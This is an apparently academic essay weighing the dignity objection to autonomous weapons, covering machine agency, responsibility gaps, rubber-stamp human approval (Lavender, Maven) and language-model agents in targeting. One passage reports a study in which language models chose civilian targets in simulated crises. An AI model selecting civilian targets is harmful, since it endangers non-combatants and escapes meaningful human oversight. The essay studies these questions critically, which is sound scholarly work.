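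The law of war differs from North Carolina's statute in more than scale. The statute applied to prisoners, who no longer threatened anyone and whose punishment was supposed to match their guilt. A soldier holding a trench, like Nagel's blameless conscript, is still a threat, and his enemies may be killed if they take time to consider him. Once he is a prisoner, that danger has passed, and the law of war forbids his captors to execute him without a trial at which he can defend himself.

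A more serious objection is that the law may ignore too much. The ICRC's 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in fighting suggests that forces should not kill even a legitimate target, or deny him a chance to surrender, where there is manifestly no need for lethal force. Several military lawyers rejected this restriction, saying the ICRC had invented it. If the ICRC is right, a patrol owes some individual judgement to a lone sentry it could easily capture. But it would owe him that judgement whatever weapon it used, and a rifleman who shot him without considering capture would wrong him too.

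The case for engagement is much stronger when the target wears no uniform. A civilian loses protection from attack only while taking a direct part in the fighting, so an attacker has to know what that particular person is doing at the time. American drone strikes on unidentified men whose pattern of behaviour resembled that of militants were troubling because the people who ordered them relied on a general description where the law required facts about an individual. An autonomous weapon with the target description "armed men travelling at night" would be open to the same objection, which the crew's long watch in (c) would partly answer.

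The relevant fact about the uniformed soldier in (d) is whether, by eleven o'clock, he has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. He could fairly complain if a commander used a weapon that can't recognise raised hands in a place where men were likely to surrender. The officer in (b) can at least stop firing if an observer reports a white flag.

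## Who decides when a machine selects the target

The officer in (b) can call off his guns because the decision to shell the trench is his. It is less obvious who decides to kill the soldier in (d). A commander released the weapon and programmers built its software, but only the weapon selected him, and it cannot respect anybody.

### Sparrow's dilemma

Sparrow built his 2016 argument around this uncertainty. It has roughly the following steps.

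1. Killing an enemy is compatible with respect only if the killer stands in the kind of relation to him that Nagel describes.
2. Either the weapon does the killing, or the person who releases the weapon kills by means of it.
3. If the weapon does the killing, the relation is missing, because a weapon is not a person.
4. If the person who releases it does the killing, the relation runs from that person to those who die, as it does when an officer launches a cruise missile.

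If the weapon is the killer, the dignity objection succeeds whatever the commander thought or felt. Sparrow says that in such a case "there is no one who decides" whether the target should live or die, and that the absence of any human intention appears profoundly disrespectful. If the commander is the killer, the targeted soldier cannot complain that nobody stood in any relation to him. In that case Sparrow has to show that the relation was disrespectful, and he does so by appealing to widely shared attitudes towards killing by machine.

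Sparrow does not commit himself to either description. He admits that treating the weapon as the killer is problematic unless it is a moral agent, and that some weapons then being designed probably had no agency at all. But he also points out that the more advocates of autonomous weapons praise a weapon's ability to make complex decisions, the harder it is to believe that it merely carries out its user's intentions. He suggests that a sophisticated weapon might be an "artificial agent", with enough agency, or enough of the appearance of it, to come between the commander's intention and the death.

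The tension is real, but it may come mainly from how the machines are advertised. A manufacturer can call a washing machine intelligent without anyone concluding that the machine chose to damage the clothes.

Skerker and colleagues doubt that an artificial agent could interrupt the relation between a commander and the victim unless it were a full moral agent. Such an agent could recognise what makes a soldier a legitimate target, so it could stand in the required relation itself. Similarly, a human mercenary's own choice comes between the victim and the officer who hired him, but the mercenary can also respect the victim or fail to. On this view, any machine that could remove the commander's relation to the soldier could also replace it with its own.

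The law of causation offers a partial check on this argument. English courts generally hold that another adult's free, deliberate and fully informed act breaks the chain of causation between a defendant and a death. A dog's bite does not break it if the defendant set the dog on the victim. This supports Skerker and colleagues. But an extraordinary natural event, such as a lightning strike, can also break the chain, and lightning is not a moral agent. Unpredictability could therefore break the chain between a commander and a death even if the weapon had no agency. This does not help Sparrow with the soldier in (d), however, because the weapon killed exactly the kind of person the commander had described, in the area and at the time he had set.

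### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow asked whom we should hold responsible when an autonomous weapon is involved in an atrocity. He argued that if the weapon were autonomous enough, we could not justly blame its programmers or the commanding officer for what it did, and that blaming the machine would make no sense. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

Most of the debate about the gap concerns wrongful deaths, but the soldier in (d) is a lawful target. The gap still matters here because Sparrow thinks that where it exists, we cannot plausibly say the commander acknowledges the humanity of those the weapon kills. If we cannot attribute their deaths to him, we also cannot attribute to him any respect shown in planning the attack.

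Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, rejects the assumption, on which the argument for a gap relies, that commanders have no control over whether the weapon inflicts harm. The commander in (d) seems to have had such control. He could have left the weapon in its crate, drawn the area to exclude the trench, or set the time limit at twenty minutes, and in each case the soldier would have lived past eleven. If the attack helps to take the position, his superiors will probably give him the credit.

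But the commander can be responsible for the soldier's death without having engaged with the soldier, just as a factory owner may be answerable for an injury to a worker she has never heard of. Showing that the commander is responsible removes one reason to deny that he could have respected the soldier, but whether he did depends on what he decided and how.

### The weapon as a tool

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (Robillard 2017) is the most direct defence of the view that humans do the killing. Robillard's summary for an Oxford blog, *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, says there are "no killer robots, just us". He thinks critics are incoherent when they imagine a weapon that makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. If the weapon is an agent in the morally relevant sense, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy. It may also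 have rights, so making it fight our wars could be a serious wrong. If it is not an agent, responsibility falls on the people who made and used it, according to what they knew or should have known and whether they could have acted differently. A death that none of them could have foreseen is an accident, morally the same as any other unforeseeable equipment malfunction.

The choice Robillard offers is too stark, because something can select a target without being responsible for the selection. A cat can choose which of two mice to chase, although nobody holds it responsible. But this doesn't show that the weapon is the killer. If a man sets his dog on two neighbours, he is the attacker even if the dog chooses which one to bite.

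Robillard's own account of the weapon may give the dignity objection more support. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether a set of decision procedures runs as software or in an office building full of workers. If that is right, the soldier in (d) dies much as if a large bureaucracy had killed him, in which one person drafted a rule, another filled in a form and nobody considered him. Nagel used a bureaucratic operation as his example of dealing with people without engaging with them. So Robillard gives good reason to think that human beings killed the soldier, but they may have done so in just the way Nagel thought disrespectful.

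Other defenders of the tool view say that the weapon decides nothing. *Crimes of Dispassion*, by Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, reports that the military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker denies that anyone cedes or delegates the decision to kill. Heller holds that these weapons only execute targeting rules that humans have programmed. Thompson Chengeta replies that people who design a machine to make all the critical decisions without human control have delegated legal and ethical judgement to it. Renic and Schwarz call the tool view true but incomplete, partly because engineers train such systems as well as program them.

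Heller's description fits a weapon programmed to compare radar signals with a stored list. It may not fit software trained on thousands of labelled images, because nobody wrote the rule that software applies, and perhaps nobody can state it. Even so, the software may be a tool. A customs officer can rely on a sniffer dog without knowing which molecules it detects, and she still decides whether to open a suitcase. But she decides this for each suitcase, whereas the commander in (d) doesn't decide whether to attack each soldier.

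In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues more generally against crediting machines with agency, though he writes about language models and does not discuss weapons. In his view, people judge whether a model's output is correct and are accountable for using it, and the output has practical standing only if people take it up. As models become more capable, he argues, crediting them with these roles has higher stakes but is just as mistaken. On this account, the words "enemy combatant" on a screen become a verdict only when an officer treats them as one.

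That fits decision-support software well but fits (d) less well, because nobody reads the weapon's classification of the soldier before it strikes. Fenoglio could answer that the commander accepted all the classifications in advance when he released the weapon. This seems right, but it means he accepted them unseen, which is what the objectors complain about.

Treating the weapon as the killer would undermine the complaint that the soldier was disrespected. On the usual view, a person's right is violated only if someone breaches a duty owed to him, and a weapon has no duties. If the weapon, rather than the commander, killed the soldier, nobody wronged him, any more than a rockfall wrongs a climber. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson held that a right can be infringed without anyone being at fault. But even if she was correct, it would not follow that anyone had disrespected the soldier,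 so an objector who thinks somebody did must still identify a human wrongdoer.

The obvious candidate is the person who left the choice to a machine, which cannot owe the soldier anything. Pfaff described a version of this idea in The Strategy Bridge, that if it is wrong to treat persons as mere means, it seems wrong to let a mere means decide how to treat them. *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) treats the weapons as carrying out targeting decisions that their programmers have made, but still objects to them because they replace human agency in war with artificial agency.

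This version of the objection does not require the weapon to be an agent. When parents leave a small child alone with a television, it is the parents who neglect the child. But artillery crews also leave a choice to objects that have no duties to anyone. When the officer in (b) shells the trench, the flight of the splinters determines which of the men in it die. An objector who condemns the commander but not the officer has to explain why leaving the choice to software is worse than leaving it to chance.

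### What the commander decides

Suppose the commander in (d) releases the weapon at nine, so its three hours end at noon, and the soldier dies at eleven. The commander's position changes between the release and the death.

| | At nine, on release | At eleven, when the weapon strikes |
|---|---|---|
| What he knows | Enemy infantry hold positions in the area, and the weapon has passed certain tests. He does not know who is there. | No more than at nine, unless he has followed the reports since |
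| What he intends | The death of any armed enemy whom the weapon finds in a fighting position | The same, although he may not be thinking about it |
| What he can change | The target description, the area, the time limit, and whether to attack at all | Nothing, if he has no radio link. With a link, he can recall the weapon, but he cannot spare this soldier in particular unless it reports him first. |

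Someone may have intended the death at eleven even though the commander was not paying attention then. An intention formed at nine can explain the death, and the person who formed it can be the killer. Someone who posts a box of poisoned chocolates is a murderer even if he is asleep when the victim opens it.

The poisoner, however, usually has a victim in mind, whereas the commander decided only that any armed enemy in a fighting position was to die if the weapon found him before noon. A speed camera is a closer comparison. A council decides that drivers who exceed the limit must pay, and the system sends out a fine without anyone considering the driver. We would not normally say that the camera decided to fine her or that nobody was responsible, but nobody made a decision about her in particular. Unlike a soldier killed by the weapon, she can appeal afterwards.

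Sparrow's claim that no one decides is therefore true at grade 2, because nobody decided about this individual, but false at grade 1, because the commander intended the deaths of people like him. The same is true of the artillery officer. The dispute about machine agency also matters less than the dilemma suggests, because a weapon leaves grade 2 unmet, however sophisticated it is, unless it is an agent that could meet the requirement itself.

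Some engineers and philosophers have suggested that autonomous weapons should contact a human whenever they meet a case that their programming cannot resolve. Sparrow replies that recognising a morally difficult case takes the same kind of judgement as resolving it. If a soldier has laid down his rifle and half raised one hand, software that doesn't detect a possible surrender won't contact anyone. A weapon that often had to contact a human would also lose its speed and its ability to fight without a radio link, two of its main military advantages.

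Francis and Karhu argue in *Getting machines to do your dirty work* that programmers may sometimes give a machine instructions that a person in its place would be wrong to carry out. One of their reasons is that programmers decide in advance, without knowing who will be harmed and who will benefit, and this ignorance can justify a choice that would be unjustified if they knew. For example, a carmaker might adopt an emergency rule that lowers everyone's risk, although a driver who made the same manoeuvre would be steering towards a pedestrian he could see.

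The reasoning fits the carmaker better than the commander, because every pedestrian can benefit from the carmaker's rule, including the one who is later harmed. The soldier in the trench gains nothing from the commander's target description, which exists to kill people like him. The commander may be justified in attacking, but only because of the soldier's liability and the value of the position. The commander's ignorance of who will die adds nothing to that justification.

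### Human approval in seconds

Suppose the commander sets the same weapon to require approval before it strikes. Its software outlines the soldier on a screen with the label "enemy combatant, 94 per cent", and four seconds later an officer presses a key to approve. The weapon is no longer operating autonomously, because a human has authorised this strike on this man. Pfaff held that humans who act on the output of decision-support systems maintain respect for the people affected. This claim is hard to accept without knowing what the officer did in those four seconds.

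Armies rarely publish how long approvals take, and one of the few official findings comes from an inquiry into an accident. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. A British board of inquiry found that the operators had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms.

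Katrina Manson reported in Bloomberg in February 2024 that an American targeting officer could approve up to 80 targets an hour with the Maven system, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. The 1,000 targets struck on the first day of the 2026 campaign against Iran average one every 86 seconds, but we can infer little from that about how long each approval took, because many officers can work at once and planners may have studied some of the targets for years.

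The most disputed evidence comes from Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published Yuval Abraham's interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, which they said had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the person was a man, and that he added nothing beyond a stamp of approval. According to the magazine, the officers knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten.

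The Israeli army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its directives required analysts to verify independently that each target met the relevant definition. Both accounts could be partly true, since officers under pressure may not follow directives. The 20-second approval may also have been only one stage in a longer process. The figure is an anonymous officer's estimate of his own practice, so it is good evidence that such approvals may have occurred, but not of how common they were.

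Time is an imperfect measure of personal engagement. Nagel's machine-gunner has only an instant to respond to the man throwing grenades, but he is responding to what that man is doing. A better test is whether the approval depended on anything about the person. If the officer using Lavender would have approved any man the system put forward, he was deciding to trust the list. His decision resembles the commander's in (d), and may have involved less thought if the commander spent an hour testing his target description.

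Such approvals still satisfy grade 2, which is a reason to think grade 2 is too weak to be worth insisting on. Someone who wants human approval to express respect needs grade 3.

Renic and Schwarz explain why an officer might not weigh the individual case even if he had the authority to refuse. They rely on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 described three processes that weaken people's inhibitions against violence. The first is authorisation, in which people hand moral judgement to an authority. Renic and Schwarz think software can serve as that authority, because its users seldom understand it fully and tend to defer to it (automation bias). The second is routinisation, which breaks killing into procedures, so each person concentrates on doing a small task well and has few occasions to ask whether it should be done at all. The third is dehumanisation, which removes the victim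 from moral consideration. An American intelligence source they cite said that analysts in the drone programme stopped using a target's name and came to see him as a "selector".

*Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) uses the same terms to explain how soldiers may lose moral skills that they no longer practise. This is plausible, but the historical evidence supports a narrower conclusion. Renic and Schwarz's examples include the British campaign against the Boers and the American practice in Vietnam of measuring success by counting enemy dead. People chose the targets in both wars, so the examples show that human decisions do not guarantee engagement. They also give some reason to fear that software will make matters worse, but they cannot show how much worse, or that a weapon that needs no approval would kill with less restraint than an officer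 who approves every target.

### What the approver sees

Even an officer who takes his time may have little to judge. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) discusses software agents built on large language models, which can break a goal into steps and carry them out without further instructions. Such an agent could combine drone video, intercepted messages and patrol reports, choose between conflicting accounts, and send another sensor to look again if the evidence was weak. In her example, a commander says that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage and asks which. The agent finds that three cameras picked up a little blue matching the hostage's clothing, and gives a probable answer with reasons.

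By the time the commander reads that answer, the software has determined what to look for and how to interpret it. Davidovic argues that this makes human judgement in that part of the process "substantively ineffectual". She concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably use such agents to combine data or manage battles in lethal operations under current and foreseeable conditions. She acknowledges that it is unclear to what extent they have done so. But in its artificial intelligence strategy of January 2026, the US defence department promises agents for work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution".

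A general with a human staff also sees information that other people have selected and interpreted, so filtering alone can't be the problem. But someone on that staff may have looked closely at the man on the screen, and the general can ask her what made her think he was armed. If an AI agent did all the earlier work, perhaps nobody has considered him at any stage.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) gives some idea of what an inattentive officer might approve. Drinkall had the language models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 choose military actions in 90 simulated crises. All three selected civilian targets, but LLaMA did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation and Gemini 0.90 times. These models are now old, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. Still, the results suggest that when an officer approves nearly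 everything, whoever chose the software may influence which people die.

Conversely, the person who engages with the target may have no authority over the strike. Suppose that an analyst has watched the soldier in the trench since dawn, as the crew does in (c), and has noticed that he seems ill and has not touched his rifle for hours. She has no authority to spare him, and the officer who does sees only a label and a map reference. The strike would satisfy a rule that a human must approve every attack, although nobody had engaged with the soldier at grade 3. The remedy might be to let the analyst stop the strike, or at least to require the officer to ask her.

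### Weapons that can switch modes

In *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018), Baker raises a practical difficulty for the objection. He expects armed forces to prefer weapons that can operate either autonomously or under remote human control. If such a weapon kills someone, outsiders will often be unable to tell which mode it was in. They would have to say that the killing might have violated the victim's dignity, but that only the person who set the switch knew whether it had.

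Baker doesn't think this refutes the objection, since a peeping Tom violates his victim's privacy even if nobody catches him. But he considers an invisible wrong an awkward basis for regulating war, because the existing rules are almost entirely about reducing physical harm and suffering, and he thinks states are more likely to obey practical rules.

The awkwardness is less unusual than he suggests. A shell that hits a hospital may be a crime or an accident, depending on what the gunners knew and intended. Bystanders cannot see that either, so investigators look for orders, radio messages and witnesses. A weapon's log could also record its mode, although the army that holds the log may refuse to release it. Wreckage can sometimes help too. If a drone carried no communications hardware, as McAuliffe reports of some Russian models, nobody was controlling it when it struck.

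The larger problem for a ban based on the drone's mode is that we might learn very little about respect from the log. Suppose two identical drones fly over the trench on different days. On the first day, the drone is in autonomous mode, and its commander has spent an hour making sure the target description excludes medics and the wounded. On the second, the drone is under human control, and according to its log, an officer approved the strike two seconds after the prompt, as he had approved the previous sixty. The ban would forbid the first attack and allow the second, although the officer gave the soldier no more thought than the commander did.

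## What a machine's decision is said to lack

Many opponents of autonomous weapons believe that even an officer who approves a strike in two seconds has something no weapon has, and that this makes his careless killing different in kind from a machine's. Some say the officer has judgement or a grasp of what death means, and others say he can act for reasons or show mercy. A more recent argument is based on terms that soldiers on both sides could accept.

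All these arguments assume that the weapon's selection of the soldier in (d) is a decision, or at least takes the place of one. A critic who thinks the commander made the only decision can therefore reject them all. The assumption is still worth granting, because the arguments may fail for other reasons.

### Human judgement

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, separates the question whether a machine could apply the laws of war as well as a soldier from the question whether it ought to decide who dies. He thinks engineers might one day answer the first with a yes, and that the answer to the second would still be no. His case comes to this:

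1. Killing in war is legitimate only if it is not arbitrary.
2. To keep a killing from being arbitrary, someone has to interpret the rules and judge whether they permit force in the case at hand.
3. That judgement has to be human.
4. An autonomous weapon uses lethal force without a human judgement of the case.
5. Nobody may therefore hand over lethal force to an autonomous weapon, however accurate it is.

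Asaro uses the case of a civilian who joins the fighting to show how much interpretation the laws of war need. Under the ICRC's guidance, such a person loses protection only if his act is likely to do enough harm, would do it directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. A man who fires at soldiers to defend his family from unlawful violence does not meet the last condition. An attacker therefore has to understand what the man is trying to do, which is very different from knowing how a bishop moves in chess. Asaro also holds that human judgement is "constitutive of the system of justice", so a machine could not acceptably replace a judge, however well it performed.

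The engagement Asaro requires does not quite match any of the four grades. He wants a considered human decision "in each and every use of force", by someone with the time, training and information to make it. Shelling a trench is one use of force, so the officer in (b) can comply by deliberating about everyone in the trench together, though that would not satisfy grade 2. The commander in (d) does not comply, because the weapon begins each use of force without him. Opponents of autonomous weapons can therefore use Asaro's requirement to condemn (d) while permitting (b).

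But the result depends on what we count as one use of force. If a three-hour barrage is a single use, releasing a weapon for three hours might be one too, and then the commander passes. Asaro counts from the moment something selects a target and attacks it. That is a sensible way to define autonomous weapons, but it does not explain why the count should matter to the soldier.

An attacker also has much less to interpret about the soldier in the trench than about the civilian, because the soldier's motives don't affect whether he is a lawful target. Asaro can reply that the law still requires attackers to consider how many lives would be lost under each option. But the commander can do that at nine o'clock, so the reply shows only that he should do it well.

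Asaro says that similar arguments might apply when a machine decides whether to arrest, deport or evict someone, or to refuse them healthcare. This makes his principle more plausible, but less helpful to the soldier. A tenant evicted by software can complain that nobody looked at her case, and the complaint is strong because she may have been ill or a payment may have been lost. If the soldier made the same complaint, we would have to ask what a person would have found by looking at the soldier's case.

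### A grasp of what a death means

As a UN investigator, Christof Heyns asked states in 2013 to suspend work on autonomous weapons until they had agreed how to deal with them. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) goes further and would forbid fully autonomous weapons even if they could save many lives. He admits that machines might target better than people do. Human compliance with the laws of war is "appallingly low", he says, and a machine would not kill out of fear or revenge.

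His reason, in passages that Haiden quotes, is that someone must "take the time and apply his or her mind" to whether force is necessary in the particular case. Whoever decides to kill, he argues, must be able to understand what he is taking from the victim. Machines do not understand the importance of life, so they must not decide. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that machines cannot understand or respect the value of a life "because they are not living beings". But being alive is not enough for understanding, since grass is alive and understands nothing. A better explanation is that only someone with a life to lose can appreciate what it is for another person to lose his.

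This is an argument for grade 3, because a person who asks whether force is necessary may conclude that it isn't. In a 2016 article on policing, Heyns wrote that another human being should "decide afresh" each time force is used against a person. That requirement fits policing, because police may shoot only as a last resort. The law of war does not generally give fighting soldiers this protection, so Heyns must rely on dignity to extend the requirement to the battlefield.

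An obvious difficulty is that soldiers often kill without thinking about the value of life. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, gives the example of the NATO pilots who bombed targets in the Kosovo war from 15,000 feet. They received coordinates, released their bombs and flew home, and he finds it hard to imagine that the value of human life was foremost in their minds. Heyns concedes that some people lack the understanding he has in mind, but says that machines "by their very nature can never have it".

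That answer requires only that the decider have the capacity, whether or not they use it. An unused capacity seems to do little for the people under the bombs. Still, we would object to a drunken judge even if his verdict were correct, and not only because drunken judges make mistakes. We want the person who decides to be capable of taking the matter seriously. If Heyns wants that too, his requirement rules out the machine but not the pilots.

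The artillery officer passes as well, but so does the commander in (d), unless only the weapon's decision counts. Heyns would allow autonomous weapons under "meaningful human control", which exists when humans are the real decision-makers to the extent that we can hold someone accountable if things go wrong. The commander's superiors could certainly hold him accountable for his target description, the area and the time limit, even though he did not apply his mind to the particular case. Heyns would probably condemn (d), since he describes people who do not make the on-the-spot decision to fire as "psychologically" absent, but his accountability test alone would not justify that.

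### The right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raise a pair of objections. The first is that no set of rules captures all of morality, so a machine that follows rules will sometimes misjudge. Their second objection would apply even to a machine that never misjudged:

1. People who kill in war ought to do so for the right reasons.
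2. Acting for a reason takes mental states, such as beliefs and desires, which machines do not have.
3. A machine therefore never kills for the right reasons, even when it kills the right people.
4. Having machines choose whom to kill is therefore open to a serious moral objection.

The first premise is much older than autonomous weapons. Augustine and Aquinas both cared about the state of a soldier's will as well as what he did. To illustrate the premise, Purves and his co-authors imagine a soldier who is a sociopath. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he never regards the harm he does to anyone as a reason against doing it. He obeys orders and the laws of war, so he kills exactly the people a conscientious soldier would have killed. Most of us would still be uneasy about sending him. Purves and his co-authors think we should be uneasy about autonomous weapons for the same reason.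 They add that armies cannot keep out every such recruit, but that letting a few slip through is different from adopting a policy of fighting with them.

On this argument, whoever or whatever selects the victim must meet grade 1. The officer in (b) meets it, because he chose the trench for reasons that make the men in it liable to attack. The commander in (d) had the same kind of reasons, but if the weapon then chose among the men who fitted his description, it did so for no reason.

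The argument has an awkward result for mines. The authors accept that a mine able to tell soldiers from children would face an objection that an ordinary mine does not, because only the discriminating mine selects whom to kill. They could still prefer it overall, since it would spare the children. But a soldier who stepped on this mine would have an extra reason to complain because its designers had tried to protect other people.

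Two of the philosophers who made this argument later pointed out a more general problem with it in a paper with Michael Skerker. They wrote that the argument "cuts both ways", because a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. The rifleman in (a) may have fired out of hatred, or to impress his friends. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, concern about motives would give us a reason to replace them with machines.

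Nobody knows how common such motives are, and an argument from principle ought not to depend on their frequency. Its defenders might do better to compare what armies aim for. An army can train its soldiers to fight for the right reasons, choose officers who do, and remove men who enjoy killing, though it will often fail. An army that lets machines choose targets is no longer trying to ensure that those killings are done for the right reasons.

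This reply strengthens the objection as a criticism of the army, but it is less clear that the soldier in the trench has a complaint. Suppose the sociopath shoots him and a conscientious rifleman shoots the man beside him, both lawfully and for the same objective. It would be strange to say that only the first man was wronged, unless the wrong lay in what the enemy expressed by sending a sociopath. The 2015 paper claims only a pro tanto wrong, which a large enough moral advantage to using the machine could outweigh.

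### The chance of mercy

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Michael Walzer discusses soldiers who could legally have shot an enemy in their sights but could not bring themselves to do it because he was naked or doing something equally ordinary. Alex Leveringhaus, a political philosopher, used the example of the naked soldier in a 2016 book to explain what autonomous weapons take away. A soldier may hold back because a naked man looks more like a fellow human being than an enemy, whereas a machine would still fire.

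Leveringhaus calls this the argument from human agency. Killing is rarely desirable even when it is permissible, so it is valuable that someone about to kill can still refuse. Once an autonomous weapon has found its target, it will carry out its programming, and no human is left to change the decision. Using such a weapon therefore involves a loss. This is clearly an argument for grade 3. In (c), for example, the crew might watch the soldier share a cigarette and ask whether they really have to kill him today.

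Leveringhaus does not claim that anyone owes a combatant the possibility of being spared. He accepts that combatants have no moral claim against being killed by their enemies. Pity, empathy and mercy can make it better to spare a man, but they do not give him a right to be spared. Leveringhaus therefore keeps his argument separate from appeals to dignity, and he allows that saving enough lives could justify losing that possibility.

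A condemned prisoner may have a right to have someone read his petition without having a right to mercy. A defender of the engagement requirement might claim that the soldier has a similar right. But the soldier has no right that his enemies come close enough to pity him, and the officer in (b) never came that close.

Misselhorn (2024), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, tries to strengthen the argument, starting from an objection. If shooting a hostage-taker is the only way to free the hostage, there may be a duty to shoot, and pity for the hostage-taker would then be misplaced. If soldiers likewise had a duty to kill, the ability to refrain would lose its value. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who has designed software to keep weapons within the laws of war, seems to believe in such a duty. His weapon would kill only when military necessity made it obligatory.

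Misselhorn replies that Arkin's military necessity comes in five degrees, whereas duties are strict, and that destroying a single convoy hardly ever decides a war. She concludes that killing in war is at most permissible. Someone therefore has to decide whether to use that permission, and must take responsibility for doing so.

Misselhorn's conclusion is too general. A sentry who lets an attacker reach a field hospital out of pity fails the patients, and he seems to have had a duty to stop the attacker. She is more convincing about a soldier who is merely sitting in a trench. But if someone has to decide whether to use a permission to kill, the commander in (d) made that decision at nine o'clock. To reach grade 3, she would have to show that someone must decide again for each man the weapon finds.

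The freedom to depart from orders allows wrongful killing as well as mercy. A rifleman who can lower his rifle out of pity can also fire after the soldier has raised his hands. And a commander can build some mercy into the machine's target description by excluding anyone who is undressed, asleep or carrying a wounded comrade. The soldier might then be more likely to survive than if he faced the rifleman. There would still be no person responding to him, and Leveringhaus could count that as a loss. But a soldier choosing before the battle would probably prefer a reliable exclusion to the chance of a stranger's pity.

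### Terms that soldiers could accept

Skerker and colleagues look for something the soldier can claim as his own. They begin with a tourist whom foreign police order out of a street. The tourist has no complaint if the officers are following proper rules, because everyone has a duty to support just institutions, abroad as well as at home, and so gives up certain claims against the officials who run them. Skerker and colleagues think each soldier similarly gives up his claim not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who keep to the rules of war, and gains permission to attack them in return.

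They call this arrangement the martial contract. Nobody signs it. A volunteer takes on its terms with the role, much as a referee takes on the rules of a game. He does not give up his right to life altogether, since anyone at all could then kill him. A terrorist who shoots him still wrongs him, and so does an enemy soldier who kills him with needless cruelty. The case against autonomous weapons follows from the question of who can be a party to the contract:

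1. A soldier gives up his claim only to those who can hold a permission to attack him.
2. Only someone who can bear duties can hold such a permission, because using it properly means taking account of other people's rights.
3. Bearing duties requires an appreciation of the value of human life, which people gain from having plans of their own and knowing that they will die.
4. A machine has no plans that matter to it and no sense of its own death.
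5. A commander cannot pass his permission on to a machine, just as an executive cannot let his seven-year-old daughter negotiate for him.
6. A soldier whom a machine targets has therefore kept his claim, and the commander who sent the machine wrongs him.

The contract permits artillery because the officer, not the gun, does the targeting, and he is capable of appreciating what it means to take a life. It requires only that he have this capacity, not that he use it when he selects a target. So it demands no more attention to the individual than grade 1 does, but it adds a condition about who may select targets. It is therefore one of the few replies to the accepted-weapons objection that treat (b) and (d) differently without exaggerating how much the artillery officer thinks about the men in the trench.

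This view also fits some other judgements. According to the paper, an army would wrong its enemies by sending trained dogs, children, or killers who enjoy killing, because soldiers cannot have given up their claim not to be killed by any of these. But the last example has a strange consequence. If a killer like this is serving unnoticed in an ordinary battalion, the men he shoots keep a claim that the men shot by his comrades have given up.

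A greater difficulty is that the argument, as its proponents concede, counts only against sophisticated weapons. If the software in (d) compares outlines with a stored pattern, the commander has kept to the contract. If he replaces it with software that can recognise surrender and weigh harm to civilians, he breaks the contract. The soldier is safer with the second weapon, but the argument gives him grounds to complain only about the use of that weapon.

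The authors defend this result by distinguishing three kinds of mistake. Soldiers get facts wrong, as when they take a camera for a gun. They also carry out sound decisions badly, for example by reacting too late, and they sometimes misjudge the moral considerations. A machine with no moral understanding could still follow the law better than soldiers do by avoiding the first two kinds. It would then be sophisticated enough to do the targeting but not to hold the permission. This position is consistent, but it makes the commander's guilt depend on the software, even though his own knowledge and intentions may have been the same in both cases.

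Conscripts pose a further problem, which the paper openly sets aside as needing a more complex argument. Many armies rely on conscripts, and the soldier in the trench may be one. If a man comes under the contract by enlisting, a conscript has given up nothing, and the rifleman in (a) wrongs him too. If the duty to support just institutions binds him even though he didn't enlist, we need to know why it requires a man the state has forced into uniform to let foreigners shoot at him.

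The contract also presupposes the moral equality of combatants, the doctrine that soldiers on both sides have the same permission to kill, whichever side is in the right. Critics, most famously Jeff McMahan, deny this. On their view, a soldier who resists an unjust invasion has done nothing to lose his right to life, so the invaders wrong him by killing him, whatever weapon they use. An invader is liable to be killed because he contributes to an unjust attack, not because he has given anyone permission to kill him. If he has lost his right not to be killed by the defenders' rifles, it is hard to see why he would keep it against their machines.

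Skerker and colleagues want to explain why people who accept moral equality recoil from killing by machine, not to convert these critics. They believe most service personnel accept moral equality. Their explanation does not cover everyone, though, as one of the three reports in a footnote that he finds death by robot no worse than death at the hands of a terrorist.

Those who accept moral equality can still question the terms of the contract. The paper compares the commander with an accountant, who may look at a client's papers but may not send them to another firm. But the accountant may send them if the client agrees, and soldiers might likewise agree to let officers on both sides use accurate machines, especially if the machines respected surrender more reliably than frightened men do. The permission would belong to the officer, and the machine would not need its own. The paper's answer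 would be that an officer who uses a sophisticated machine no longer counts as the one who targets. The argument then depends on that claim about agency, which the contract cannot establish.

### Consciousness

Haiden thinks most of these complaints are really about consciousness, by which he means that there is something it is like to be a person, to feel pain or enjoy a meal. He imagines a weapon that reasons at length about how to preserve human life, never fires out of fear, and risks its own destruction to avoid killing. It would take more account of the value of life than an exhausted soldier might. If Heyns would still object to this weapon, his objection must be that it feels nothing, since it does think.

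Haiden takes his account of why this might matter from the philosopher Uriah Kriegel, who bases recognition respect on consciousness. A waiter we might treat as a minor character in our day has his own point of view, from which we are the minor character. The argument against autonomous weapons would then be that a machine without consciousness violates a conscious being's dignity when it kills him, because respect for him requires his killer to recognise his point of view, which such a machine cannot do.

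The first of these premises is the weak one. If consciousness gives a person dignity, that explains why killing him is serious, but not what his killer has to be like. Haiden considers several ways to connect the two and finds that none shows a violation in every case.

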